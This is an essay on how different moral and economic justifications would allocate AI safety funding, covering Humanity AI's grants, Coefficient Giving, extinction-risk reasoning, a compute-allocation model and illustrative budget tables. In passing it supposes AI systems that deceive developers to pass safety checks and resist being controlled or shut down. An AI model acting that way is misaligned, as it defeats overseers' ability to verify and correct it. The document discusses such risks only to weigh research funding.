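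In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen raises the possibility that human rights include something that the idea of human capability leaves out. He had noted in 1979 that a woman's claim to equal pay rests on her doing the same work as the men, not on how much better off the money would make her. The claim to a fair hearing is similar, since a worker has a grievance if nobody listened to her appeal, even if she would have lost it anyway.

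Democratic control of AI can be valued as a means or as an end in itself. As a means, it helps because people who live with a system often notice faults that its designers miss, as in the case of the patients without freezers. As an end, it matters because people should have a say in the rules they live under, even if experts would have chosen the same rules. The president of one foundation takes the second view in Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, calling the future of AI "a democratic challenge" rather than a technical problem for engineers.

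London and Heidari's account of domination supports her view. If a few companies can shape everyone's choices, those companies have power over people even while they behave well. But a democratic majority can dominate people too, for instance by voting to put welfare claimants under AI surveillance. A threshold that applies to each person separately would protect the claimants from the majority as well as from companies.

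### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations, is the closest thing to a large budget for these aims. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar and the MacArthur Foundation as joint leaders. The other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Spread evenly, the money would come to $100 million a year, slightly more than the core budgets of the British and American government testing institutes combined.

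Each member has agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation, security includes driverless cars and automated lending decisions. The members also have a pooled fund, which announced "more than $18 million" in grants on 12 May 2026. Only $8 million of this went to chosen projects, and the other $10 million was for a later open competition.

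The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives the fullest list of the first grants. The last column below is a judgement about whether each grant's stated purpose would reduce harm from AI systems, including through public oversight.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | AI safety spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on accountability for AI's effects on work, climate and government | Yes |
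| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Defending civil rights and liberties through advocacy and law | Yes |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms | Yes |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding the technology industry to account for its economic effects | Yes, if economic harm counts |
| AI Civics, led by Data & Society | $3 million | Giving communities a say over AI, starting in public libraries | Partly |
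| Council on Foreign Relations LEAD AI | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion | Partly |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | Research led by communities | Partly |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by companies, academics, media and civil society | Partly |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Helping journalists to report on AI | Partly |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges that are adopting AI | Partly |
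| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Exploring memory through art and technology | No |

About $2 million of the $8 million is clearly AI safety spending. Another $5.5 million also counts if the funder's definition of AI safety includes public debate, journalism and practical guidance. None of the stated purposes includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities or keeping advanced systems under human control. Observer reports that other donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, do fund research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

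Humanity AI shares many of Sen's and Nussbaum's aims, but its funders' launch statements and grant announcements cite neither of them, nor the capability approach. Michele Jawando, who now runs Omidyar Network, comes closest to the theory in the Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025), where she complains that AI companies mostly offer efficiency, which is "not flourishing". She also told the Associated Press in 2026 that she wants people to "feel agency and power", though Sen and Nussbaum would want people to have that power as well. A Ford Foundation director refers to fundamental rights and human dignity in that foundation's announcement.

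The $10 million competition fits the theory better than some of the first grants do. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers between $75,000 and $1 million for projects led by the people whom AI affects. Its examples include workers seeking enforceable standards for AI, audits of whether systems work as intended, and campaigns against AI surveillance at work. All three could help the worker in the second warehouse. The call excludes projects that mainly promote the use of AI, which a government seeking growth might fund first. It also excludes pure research, and it covers education, work and culture but not security. Applications closed on 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026).

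### From a list to a budget

Sen never settled on a list of human capabilities. Nussbaum thinks this leaves his approach too vague, because some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful and some limit other freedoms. For example, an employer's freedom to monitor staff reduces their privacy. She proposes a list of ten capabilities, which a critic could call just one philosopher's choice. She answers that the list is open to revision, that each society can fill in the details, and that it overlaps heavily with rights many countries already recognise.

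This is a reasonable defence of the list as a statement of what matters, but the list gives a funder little help in choosing projects, because every grant in the table would probably fit somewhere on it. Even the Kinfolk Tech grant, the hardest to describe as safety spending, fits under "senses, imagination and thought".

Choosing is harder still because the approach has no exchange rate between human capabilities. As Ratti and Graves read Nussbaum, a society should not trade one of the ten for another. Suppose three safety measures cost the same and would lift these numbers of people above the threshold:

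| Measure | Health | Control over one's environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 |
| B | 800 | 300 |
| C | 500 | 1,000 |

A is better than B on both capabilities, so a funder can reject B without weighting them, but choosing between A and C requires weights. If both capabilities count equally, C wins by 1,500 to 1,400. If health counts double, A wins by 2,400 to 2,000. Sen admitted from the start that weighting was a serious problem and that the answer would vary between cultures. Nussbaum accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities. Officials with one budget would still have to choose the weights, much as they would for a score of overall flourishing.

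The threshold is just as important and just as unsettled. Ratti and Graves remark that it is unclear where Nussbaum would set it. Once someone sets it, though, they can work out a budget. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide a million benefit claims a year, and the threshold requires a human review for anyone who asks. If 2 per cent of claimants ask and each review costs £50, the bill is £1 million. If the threshold also requires an adviser for each of these cases, at £300 per case, the bill rises to £7 million. The theory doesn't determine which threshold is right, but it shifts the argument from money to what claimants need, which voters can judge for themselves.

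The capability approach has the most difficulty with a small chance of extinction. Extinction would destroy every human capability, so it is clearly bad under that approach, but a 1 in 100,000 chance of it leaves everyone above the threshold today. London and Heidari's two conditions compare a person's options before and after she encounters an AI system, and they do not account for probability. A funder who applies them to the worst possible outcome would have to reject almost everything, including ambulances, because ambulances sometimes crash, while a funder who applies them only to the most likely outcome would ignore the risk of extinction.

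London and Heidari argue that AI systems designed to respect people's basic interests will be less likely to cause them major or minor harm. This seems right, but developers would need to know that a system actually respects those interests, and a deceptive system could pass their checks.

A funder could instead include risk in the threshold, for example by deciding that nobody should face more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of death from an AI system they never agreed to. This would address the lack of consent that critics of pricing lives object to. It might also justify limits on AI development that a ministry focused on economic growth would reject. But because the threshold applies to each person separately, it would treat a 1 in a million chance of everyone dying together the same as an independent 1 in a million chance of death for each person.

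This approach can justify research on shutting down a deceptive AI system without an estimate of extinction risk, because being able to switch off a machine is a human capability. It is a large-scale version of the warehouse worker's power to refuse a shift. But the approach gives a funder no way to work out how much of the budget to move from reviews for benefit claimants to this research.

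## Preventing catastrophe as an end in itself

A funder who wants to prevent human extinction for its own sake can pay for research on shutting down a deceptive AI system without showing that the research will raise output or make anyone more satisfied. Such funders usually also want to prevent a lasting loss of control, in which people survive but AI systems hold power that nobody can take back. Philosophers call both outcomes existential catastrophes.

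A funder can value preventing catastrophe for its own sake without putting it above everything else. Parents also value their children's safety for its own sake, but they let them cross the road. The funder has to decide how much prevention matters compared with other ends, and which projects would achieve the most with the money.

### Why extinction would be bad

The simplest reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill about eight billion people. Jones argues for large safety budgets based on what those people would pay to survive, as do Shulman and Thornley. One can also hold that their deaths are worth preventing regardless of what they would pay.

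Concern for future generations is a different reason to prevent catastrophe. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and history might continue for millions of years.

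Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that at least 10^16 people (ten thousand trillion) could still live if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. Longtermism is the view that effects on these people should weigh heavily in decisions today. In its strong form, it is the view that these effects should usually weigh most.

The choice between these two reasons greatly changes how effective a safety grant has to be. A $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should prevent 67,000 deaths, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). To save as many lives on average, an AI safety grant of the same size would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 120,000 if only people alive today count. If Bostrom's future people count equally, a reduction of 1 in 150 billion would be enough.

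A third reason to prevent catastrophe concerns the past. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Each generation inherits languages, sciences and unfinished projects, and extinction would end all of them.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler helps to separate the reasons for preventing human extinction. In it, everyone alive becomes infertile but lives to a normal age. Nobody dies early, so early deaths can't explain why this would be terrible. Scheffler expects that many people would also lose interest in work such as medical research or writing, because so much of it depends on others carrying it on. Someone could therefore care about humanity's survival without adding up trillions of future lives.

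### Whether later people count for less

Governments discount later benefits to allow for disasters and because people will probably be richer by then. These reasons justify giving less weight to a future pound, but not to a future person's suffering. Discounting the suffering itself requires a pure time preference, which gives a person's welfare less weight simply because it comes later.

If future lives are discounted at even 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A population of constant size that lasted forever would count for only as much as 100 undiscounted years of that population, so the future would no longer outweigh everything else.

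The economist Frank Ramsey called pure time preference ethically indefensible in 1928. Ord agrees, and would discount future lives only for the chance that humanity goes extinct first. Kenneth Arrow, also an economist, objected that with no time preference at all, people today could owe enormous sacrifices to the many generations after them. He thought people are morally allowed to give extra weight to themselves and those close to them. Arrow's argument is a good reason to limit what anyone has to give up, but it doesn't show that pain matters less in 2500 than in 2026.

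Some philosophers raise a deeper objection, that nobody is harmed by not being born. On this view, AI killing everyone next year would not harm those 10^16 future people, and most of the longtermist case disappears at any discount rate. The deaths of people alive today would still count, and discounting hardly affects them. At 1 per cent a year, a death in 20 years counts for 82 per cent of a death now.

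### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving funds AI safety mainly to prevent catastrophe for its own sake, but it also sees safety as part of technological progress. Making self-driving cars safer, for example, was a large part of making them work.

The foundation accepts that advancing science and preventing catastrophe can conflict. It funds efforts to improve how science works, which could speed up dangerous biology as well as useful biology. Berger and Oehlsen report that it reserves about 20 per cent of those grants for projects that should also help biosecurity, and judges this enough to make the grants beneficial to biosecurity overall. So a funder can value prevention for its own sake and still accept some risk in exchange for scientific progress.

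Coefficient Giving will give up any profit from its investments in AI safety and biosecurity companies by donating the shares to buy malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The donations are meant to keep its policy work independent by leaving it with no financial interest in the companies it funds.

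Coefficient Giving applies three tests when it chooses a cause, which Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* sets out:

- Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. A lower chance of global catastrophe counts here, alongside higher incomes and better health.
- Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large donors.
- Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to make significant progress.

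Market failure helps explain why a problem is neglected. Future people cannot buy safety or vote for it, and Berger and Oehlsen note that unprecedented global risks have no large market or natural group of voters behind them.

Until recently, it was easy to show that AI safety was neglected. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient Giving also claims that it can usually offer new donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant its main donor would make, partly because some policy groups need money from several sources to be credible. But it was trying to recruit donors, and it published no calculation behind that range.

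The foundation's own spending has since grown quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is about 11 times the core budgets of the British and American testing institutes combined. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its recent grants include these:

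| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | Alignment research at a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Two years | Research on keeping control of AI systems that resist it |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Public data on the progress and economics of AI |
| Institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million | Initial grant | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

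These sums weaken the case that AI safety lacks money. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level of $9 billion to $15 billion, it is now at most 15 times Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants alone. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can find and check projects. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main constraint, so a skilled grantmaker may now add more than another million dollars would.

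### Finding the cheapest reduction in risk

Economics is still useful to a funder who has already decided to reduce the risk. Suppose better guards and a new chip would each halve the chance that someone steals a dangerous AI model, and the chip costs half as much as the guards. The funder should buy the chip, whatever she thinks human survival is worth. This is cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares ways of reaching the same goal without putting a price on the goal.

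Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies this reasoning to computing power. In the model, one AI company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research on model capability, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at everything in 18 months. A catastrophe means people permanently lose control of AI.

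A regulator wants more safety research and can take the computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan measures the cost of both in the same unit, the value of services that customers lose:

- If customers give up computing power, they get less service during the 18 months, but every new AI capability arrives on time.
- If capability research gives it up, better AI arrives later. So does the day when that research ends and its computing power becomes available to customers. But safety researchers have more time to prepare for each new level of capability.

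The regulator also sets a service budget, the most that customers may lose. In the main case it is 11.5 per cent of the value of services during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them. If customers pay the whole cost at a constant rate, the share they keep, i, therefore satisfies

1 − √(i ÷ 45%) = 11.5%,

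which gives i = 35.2%. The other 9.8 percentage points raise the share for safety research from 5 to 14.8 per cent.

At that point, moving one more unit of computing power from capability research would remove 25 per cent more danger than moving it from customers, because of the extra time. Whether it is also cheaper depends on what happens when capability research ends:

| Share customers can use afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
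|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Customers lose the same amount whichever of the two sources is used if they can use 63.5 per cent of the computing power afterwards. Above that share, they gain enough from finishing early that they are better off giving up some service now. Below it, some computing power should come from capability research too.

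At this budget, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of its funding. Safety knowledge protects against every later danger, so early work is worth more. In the best customer-funded plan Gan tested, safety research starts with over a third of all computing power and falls back to 5 per cent halfway to the final level of capability.

| Plan | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
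| No extra safety research | 75.0% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 57.7% |
| Customers give up most of it early | 51.0% |
| Capability research may contribute too, when customers can use only 45% | 50.1% |

To get these probabilities, Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a total, H, and uses

probability = 1 − e^(−H).

The early plan lowers the probability from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, which reduces H from about 1.39 to about 0.71 and so removes roughly half the danger. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, the same plan also removes about half the danger, lowering the probability to 14 per cent.

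None of these probabilities is an estimate of the real risk. Gan again took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40 per cent, a figure based on the same scenario. If safety research is less effective than that, the plan would reduce the risk by less. The model also includes only one company, and represents pressure from rivals as a 12-month limit on how long that company can delay.

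The 63.5 per cent threshold is just as sensitive to the assumptions. If the value of services levels off faster than a square root, the threshold can rise above 100 per cent, and capability research should contribute in every case. The same happens if capability research uses more than 64 per cent of computing power at the start. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go on serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research should contribute. But the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

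The model can rank ways of paying for safety but doesn't determine how much to spend. Gan chose the 11.5 per cent budget without deriving it from the value of survival. A larger budget would buy more safety, and a regulator would still have to judge what survival is worth to decide how large the budget should be.

### When the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that, for someone who cares about the long-term future, a reduction in risk can be worth less when the world is more dangerous. If every century is dangerous, people who survive this one will probably not last much longer.

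In his simplest model, every century is equally good and has the same risk of extinction, r. A measure that lowers the risk in this century only then adds, on average,

reduction in risk ÷ r

centuries to humanity's future. If r is 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.05 centuries, or five years. If r is 1 per cent, the same cut adds a full century. Removing all of this century's risk also adds one century on average, however high the risk was. That would be an enormous benefit, but it is nothing like a share of Bostrom's billion years.

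Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds ten centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the risk will fall so far and stay low for so long. Gan similarly assumes in the main case that the danger ends once the most advanced AI is finished, perhaps because AI that people still control can help make its successors safe. In one case where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe is still 99.25 per cent even with extra safety research.

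Some safety work would also reduce the risk in later centuries. A reliable way to shut down AI systems could lower the risk from 20 to 19 per cent in every century, which would add about 26 years instead of five. Thorstad's argument therefore supports lasting methods and institutions over measures that only protect humanity for the next few years. It barely weakens the case based on people alive today, who would want to survive this century even if the next one were just as dangerous.

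### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Multiplying small probabilities by 10^16 lives can justify almost any project. A $1 million grant with a one in ten trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 1,000 lives on average, compared with about 240 if the money were spent on malaria nets. Nobody could tell whether the chance was one in ten trillion or zero. Someone who described a larger future could claim the money for a less likely project, and philosophers call a theory that allows this fanatical.

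Supporters of AI safety can reply that they don't think the danger is tiny. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century. That answers part of the objection, but a grant's value depends on how much it changes the risk, and a single grant may still change it very little.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. A rule that ignored anything below 1 in a billion would reject the grant in the example. But if it were applied to each grant separately, it would also reject 1,000 grants that each lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, even though together they would lower it by 1 in 10 million. The rule makes more sense when applied to a whole programme, whose effect is also easier to argue about.

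A funder can also divide its budget among several views of how to do good instead of relying on one calculation, as Coefficient Giving does. In August it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets, of which $212 million came from the foundation itself (Coefficient Giving, 2026). A longtermist following Bostrom's arithmetic should probably have spent that money on AI safety. Dividing the budget avoids fanaticism, but the foundation has to choose the proportions by judgement.

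### Has the money moved away from present harms?

Critics also argue that concern about extinction draws attention and money away from harm that AI does now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but reject the longtermist method. They argue that under this method, a 1 per cent chance of affecting almost endless future generations will always outweigh a violation of someone's rights today, so the two can never be treated as comparable. They add that expert surveys about AI produce personal judgements, not frequencies like those of coin tosses.

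The criticism of arithmetic that multiplies by future generations is strong, and it overlaps with the problem of fanaticism. But a funder can put prevention first without that arithmetic, because extinction would kill everyone alive. Rights count for prevention as well as against it, since an AI disaster would violate the rights of the people it killed.

Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against a serious threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harm from existing AI systems can worsen other existential risks. If so, some work on present harms would also help prevent catastrophe, although nobody has measured how much.

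AlgorithmWatch offers weak evidence that AI safety research has taken money from research on AI's effects on society. It cites a 2023 tally in which Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given $336 million to AI safety research. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic advertised fewer research jobs on effects on society than on more speculative dangers in August 2025. The tally covers only safety funding, and the advertisements cover two companies in one month. Neither shows what the funders and companies would have done otherwise.

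The evidence about public attention is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, reports over 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain. People who read warnings about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. Funding may respond differently, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both problems.

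Field-wide totals suggest that funding has grown for both AI safety and work on AI's present harms. Humanity AI promised $500 million for work on AI's effects on society in October 2025, while Coefficient Giving was more than doubling its AI safety grants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success brought investment into AI, which then increased concern about existential risk. The same success could have raised funding for work on present harms, which might have grown even faster without competition from AI safety.

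At Coefficient Giving, AI safety has not crowded out global health. The largest share of its main donors' giving so far has gone to health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and the foundation is increasing its health grants this year. But these grants address problems such as malaria, which AI does not cause, so they don't show whether AI safety has crowded out funding for work on biased algorithms or surveillance.

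Longtermist funders could also affect present harms through politics. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that their foundation is usually sceptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks, and often finds rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. If legislators listen to groups that share this view, a law against unfair hiring software could lose support even if no grants moved from work on present harms to work on catastrophic risks.

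## What each justification would fund from the same budget

Two funders can agree about what a safety project would achieve and still disagree about paying for it, because they value different results. Suppose a British funder has £100 million and six applicants. Each wants £50 million, so the funder can support two:

- Reliability standards would help businesses find AI tools that make fewer mistakes.
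- Misuse testing would check whether AI models help people to carry out cyber or biological attacks.
- Alignment research would look for ways to make AI systems pursue intended goals and accept being shut down.
- Chatbot trials would measure long-term effects on users and lead companies to redesign their products.
- Worker and community oversight would let people challenge decisions that AI makes about them.
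- Incident response would get power, hospitals and networks running again after an AI failure or attack.

The next table gives the effects of each project over ten years, compared with what would happen without it. All the figures are invented, and none is discounted.

| Effect | Reliability standards | Misuse testing | Alignment research | Chatbot trials | Worker oversight | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
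| Extra profit for AI companies | £120m | £20m | £30m | −£20m | −£30m | £40m |
| Extra national output | £400m | £150m | £60m | £10m | £30m | £250m |
| Share of damage from hostile attacks prevented | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Losses avoided | £150m | £300m | £80m | £15m | £40m | £400m |
| UK deaths avoided in ordinary incidents | 20 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Direct gain in life satisfaction, in WELLBYs | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 2,000 |
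| People brought up to a basic threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Cut in the chance of extinction, per 100 million | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction for one person for a year. The chatbot figure assumes that a million users each gain 0.05 points for two years. The oversight figure assumes that 200,000 workers each gain 0.1 points for three years. "Losses avoided" leaves out deaths and extinction.

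Extinction would kill about 70 million people in Britain, so cutting its chance by 1 in a million prevents 70 British deaths on average. Alignment research therefore prevents 70 deaths, and misuse testing prevents 94 (80 in ordinary incidents and 14 by lowering the chance of extinction). For well-being, each death again counts as a loss of 280 WELLBYs.

| Justification | Reliability standards | Misuse testing | Alignment research | Chatbot trials | Worker oversight | Incident response |
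|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| National security | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5= | 5= | 2 |
| Avoided losses | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Lives valued in money | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Well-being | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Human capability | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Catastrophe prevention | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

A group of AI companies would fund only the reliability standards and keep the other £50 million, because no other project earns back its cost in profit. Putting a price on life affects which projects are worth funding, but not their order in the fifth row, since it multiplies the deaths each project prevents by the same number. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses (about £7.5 million), every project except worker oversight would justify its £50 million by the deaths it prevents alone.

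The well-being row leaves out higher incomes. If every £13,000 of extra output counted as one WELLBY, reliability standards would rise from last place to third, but chatbot trials and worker oversight would still rank above them.

### Changing one assumption

The effect of alignment research on extinction risk is the hardest number in the example to estimate. Here is how its rank changes if that one number is ten times smaller or larger:

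| Cut in the chance of extinction | Lives | Well-being | Catastrophe prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million (original) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alignment research's rank stays the same in the other five rows. The debate over how well it works therefore matters a great deal to some funders and not at all to others.

Whose lives the funder counts can matter as much as the evidence. The UK government's Green Book normally counts only UK residents. If the funder counted all eight billion people, alignment research would prevent 8,000 expected deaths at the original estimate, and misuse testing would prevent about 1,700.

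### Which projects have the widest support

Incident response ranks in the top three under seven of the eight justifications, and misuse testing under six. Both rank high because nearly everyone wants hospitals to stay open and attacks to fail. The UK's October 2026 package similarly gave most of its money to security.

The other four projects have narrower justifications. Reliability standards rank in the top two only when the goal is profit or growth. Alignment research, which Coefficient Giving funds heavily, ranks there only when the goal is saving lives or preventing catastrophe. Chatbot trials and worker oversight need a funder who cares about well-being or human capability, as the foundations in Humanity AI seem to.

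So a funder unsure of its reasons might choose incident response and misuse testing. I would be a little suspicious of that choice if it came from counting how many justifications support each project, because profit, growth and avoided losses largely measure the same commercial benefits. For five of the eight justifications, the pair also leaves out the top-ranked project.

### Adding the benefits together

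A funder might prefer to add up the benefits instead of comparing ranks. The danger is counting some of them twice. When a power cut closes a factory, its lost production is a loss, and preventing the power cut also raises national output. Suppose the overlaps are as follows:

| Project | Extra output | Losses avoided | Counted in both | Simple sum | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability standards | £400m | £150m | £100m | £550m | £450m |
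| Misuse testing | £150m | £300m | £150m | £450m | £300m |
| Incident response | £250m | £400m | £250m | £650m | £400m |

Incident response ranks first in the simple sum, but reliability standards rank first in the correct total. Profit can't be added either, because it is already part of output. The security row can't be added because much of the damage from attacks is already counted in the avoided losses.

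The UK government tells officials not to use changes in national output to compare options. It treats goods and services sold in markets as one part of a proposal's social value, which also includes health, security and the environment. Growth can still be one of a proposal's objectives.

Deaths and life satisfaction can be converted to money at the official £13,000 per WELLBY and added to the total. Chatbot trials then rank first at more than £1.3 billion, followed by worker oversight at more than £800 million and misuse testing at about £640 million. But the chatbot figure is based on a guess that users gain 0.05 points of life satisfaction. At 0.02 points, the trials would fall below misuse testing. Adding the benefits is legitimate here, but it makes the choice of where to spend £50 million depend on one weak estimate.

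### Values with no common scale

Some philosophers object to calculating a total at all. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use a tool, respect a stranger and love a friend. In her view, a price is suitable for things people use, but not for what they owe one another. She also doubted that wages reveal the value of life. A mother who takes a dangerous job may be doing it out of duty to her family, not because she sets a low price on her own safety.

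Values with no common unit may still be comparable. Someone can judge that a cure for a fatal disease matters more than a slightly faster chatbot without a unit for measuring either. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) describes incommensurable things as those that "lack a common measure", but philosophers have used the word for several different ideas.

To say that one thing is better than another, we need a respect in which to compare them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls a "covering consideration". It gives the number four and the colour blue as examples of things that nobody can compare for tastiness. "Which project is best for AI safety?" may be too vague to answer until the funder says what safety is for.

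Even then, there may be no best option. Suppose the funder can't decide between chatbot trials and worker oversight. If the two were exactly equal in value, making the trials £1,000 cheaper should tip the choice in their favour, but it probably wouldn't. Chang has argued that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. More data on life satisfaction would not necessarily settle the choice.

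Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that every choice implies a price anyway. Incident response avoids £100 million more in losses than misuse testing, and misuse testing prevents about 50 more deaths. A funder who looked only at those two effects and chose incident response would be accepting about £2 million for each life not saved. If it also refused another project that saved lives for £1 million each, it could have saved more people with the same money.

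The UK government argues that leaving the risk of death out of an appraisal would in effect treat human safety as worth nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who accepts that some values differ in kind, has defended cost-benefit analysis as a check on people's tendency to overreact to vivid dangers and overlook less vivid ones.

I think these replies answer anyone who hopes to avoid trade-offs, but they don't show that money captures everything at stake. Officials seem to agree in practice. The Green Book treats national security as generally impossible to express in money, and it calls for a "balanced judgement" rather than simply the highest ratio of benefits to costs. Officials usually judge defence projects by what they achieve for their cost.

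Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, finds problems with the two obvious ways to handle incommensurable benefits. Analysts can report several measures side by side, as in the table of ranks, but the funder still has to make the decision. Or they can keep a single total and accept that it misrepresents the real values, in which case the decision depends on whoever chose how much each benefit counts relative to the others.

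### Minimum thresholds

A funder can avoid some exchange rates between values by setting minimums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher James Griffin's distinction between two ways one value might take priority over another. If health "trumps" convenience, even the smallest improvement in health is worth more than any amount of convenience. Under the weaker idea of "discontinuity", one value can take priority only once people have enough of the other.

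Discontinuity is the more useful idea for a budget. Suppose the projects can now be bought in parts, with benefits proportional to spending. The funder sets two minimums: giving at least 150,000 people the power to challenge an AI decision, at a cost of £37.5 million, and cutting the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 2 million through alignment research, at a cost of £25 million. The remaining £37.5 million can go wherever it produces the largest monetary benefit.

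Minimums work well when they cost little relative to the budget. If the funder doubled both minimums, they would cost £125 million and exceed the budget. The funder would then have to decide how much human oversight to give up for a lower risk of extinction, which is the trade-off the minimums were supposed to avoid.

### Splitting the budget between moral views

A funder may also be unsure which justification is right. The funder could multiply each project's value under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, then add up the results for each project. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) points out that views with enormous stakes can then control the decision even if the funder thinks them unlikely.

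Suppose the funder gives a 10 per cent probability to the view that 10^16 future people count as much as people alive today. On that view, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in a million is worth 10 billion lives. Multiplying by 10 per cent gives 1 billion, which is more than worker oversight could achieve. If the funder gave the view a probability of only one in a million, the result would still be 10,000 lives.

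A funder can instead give each plausible view a share of the money, which Coefficient Giving calls worldview diversification. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained the policy with questions such as how much a chicken matters compared with a person. He argued that thoughtful people disagree so much on these questions that a single ranking of charities would be fragile.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* admits that the usual reason for spreading investments doesn't apply to donors, because they can't go bankrupt by failing to do good. It argues for splitting the budget because of deep uncertainty about values. Splitting also makes practical sense because the first £10 million given to a small field usually does more than the tenth £10 million.

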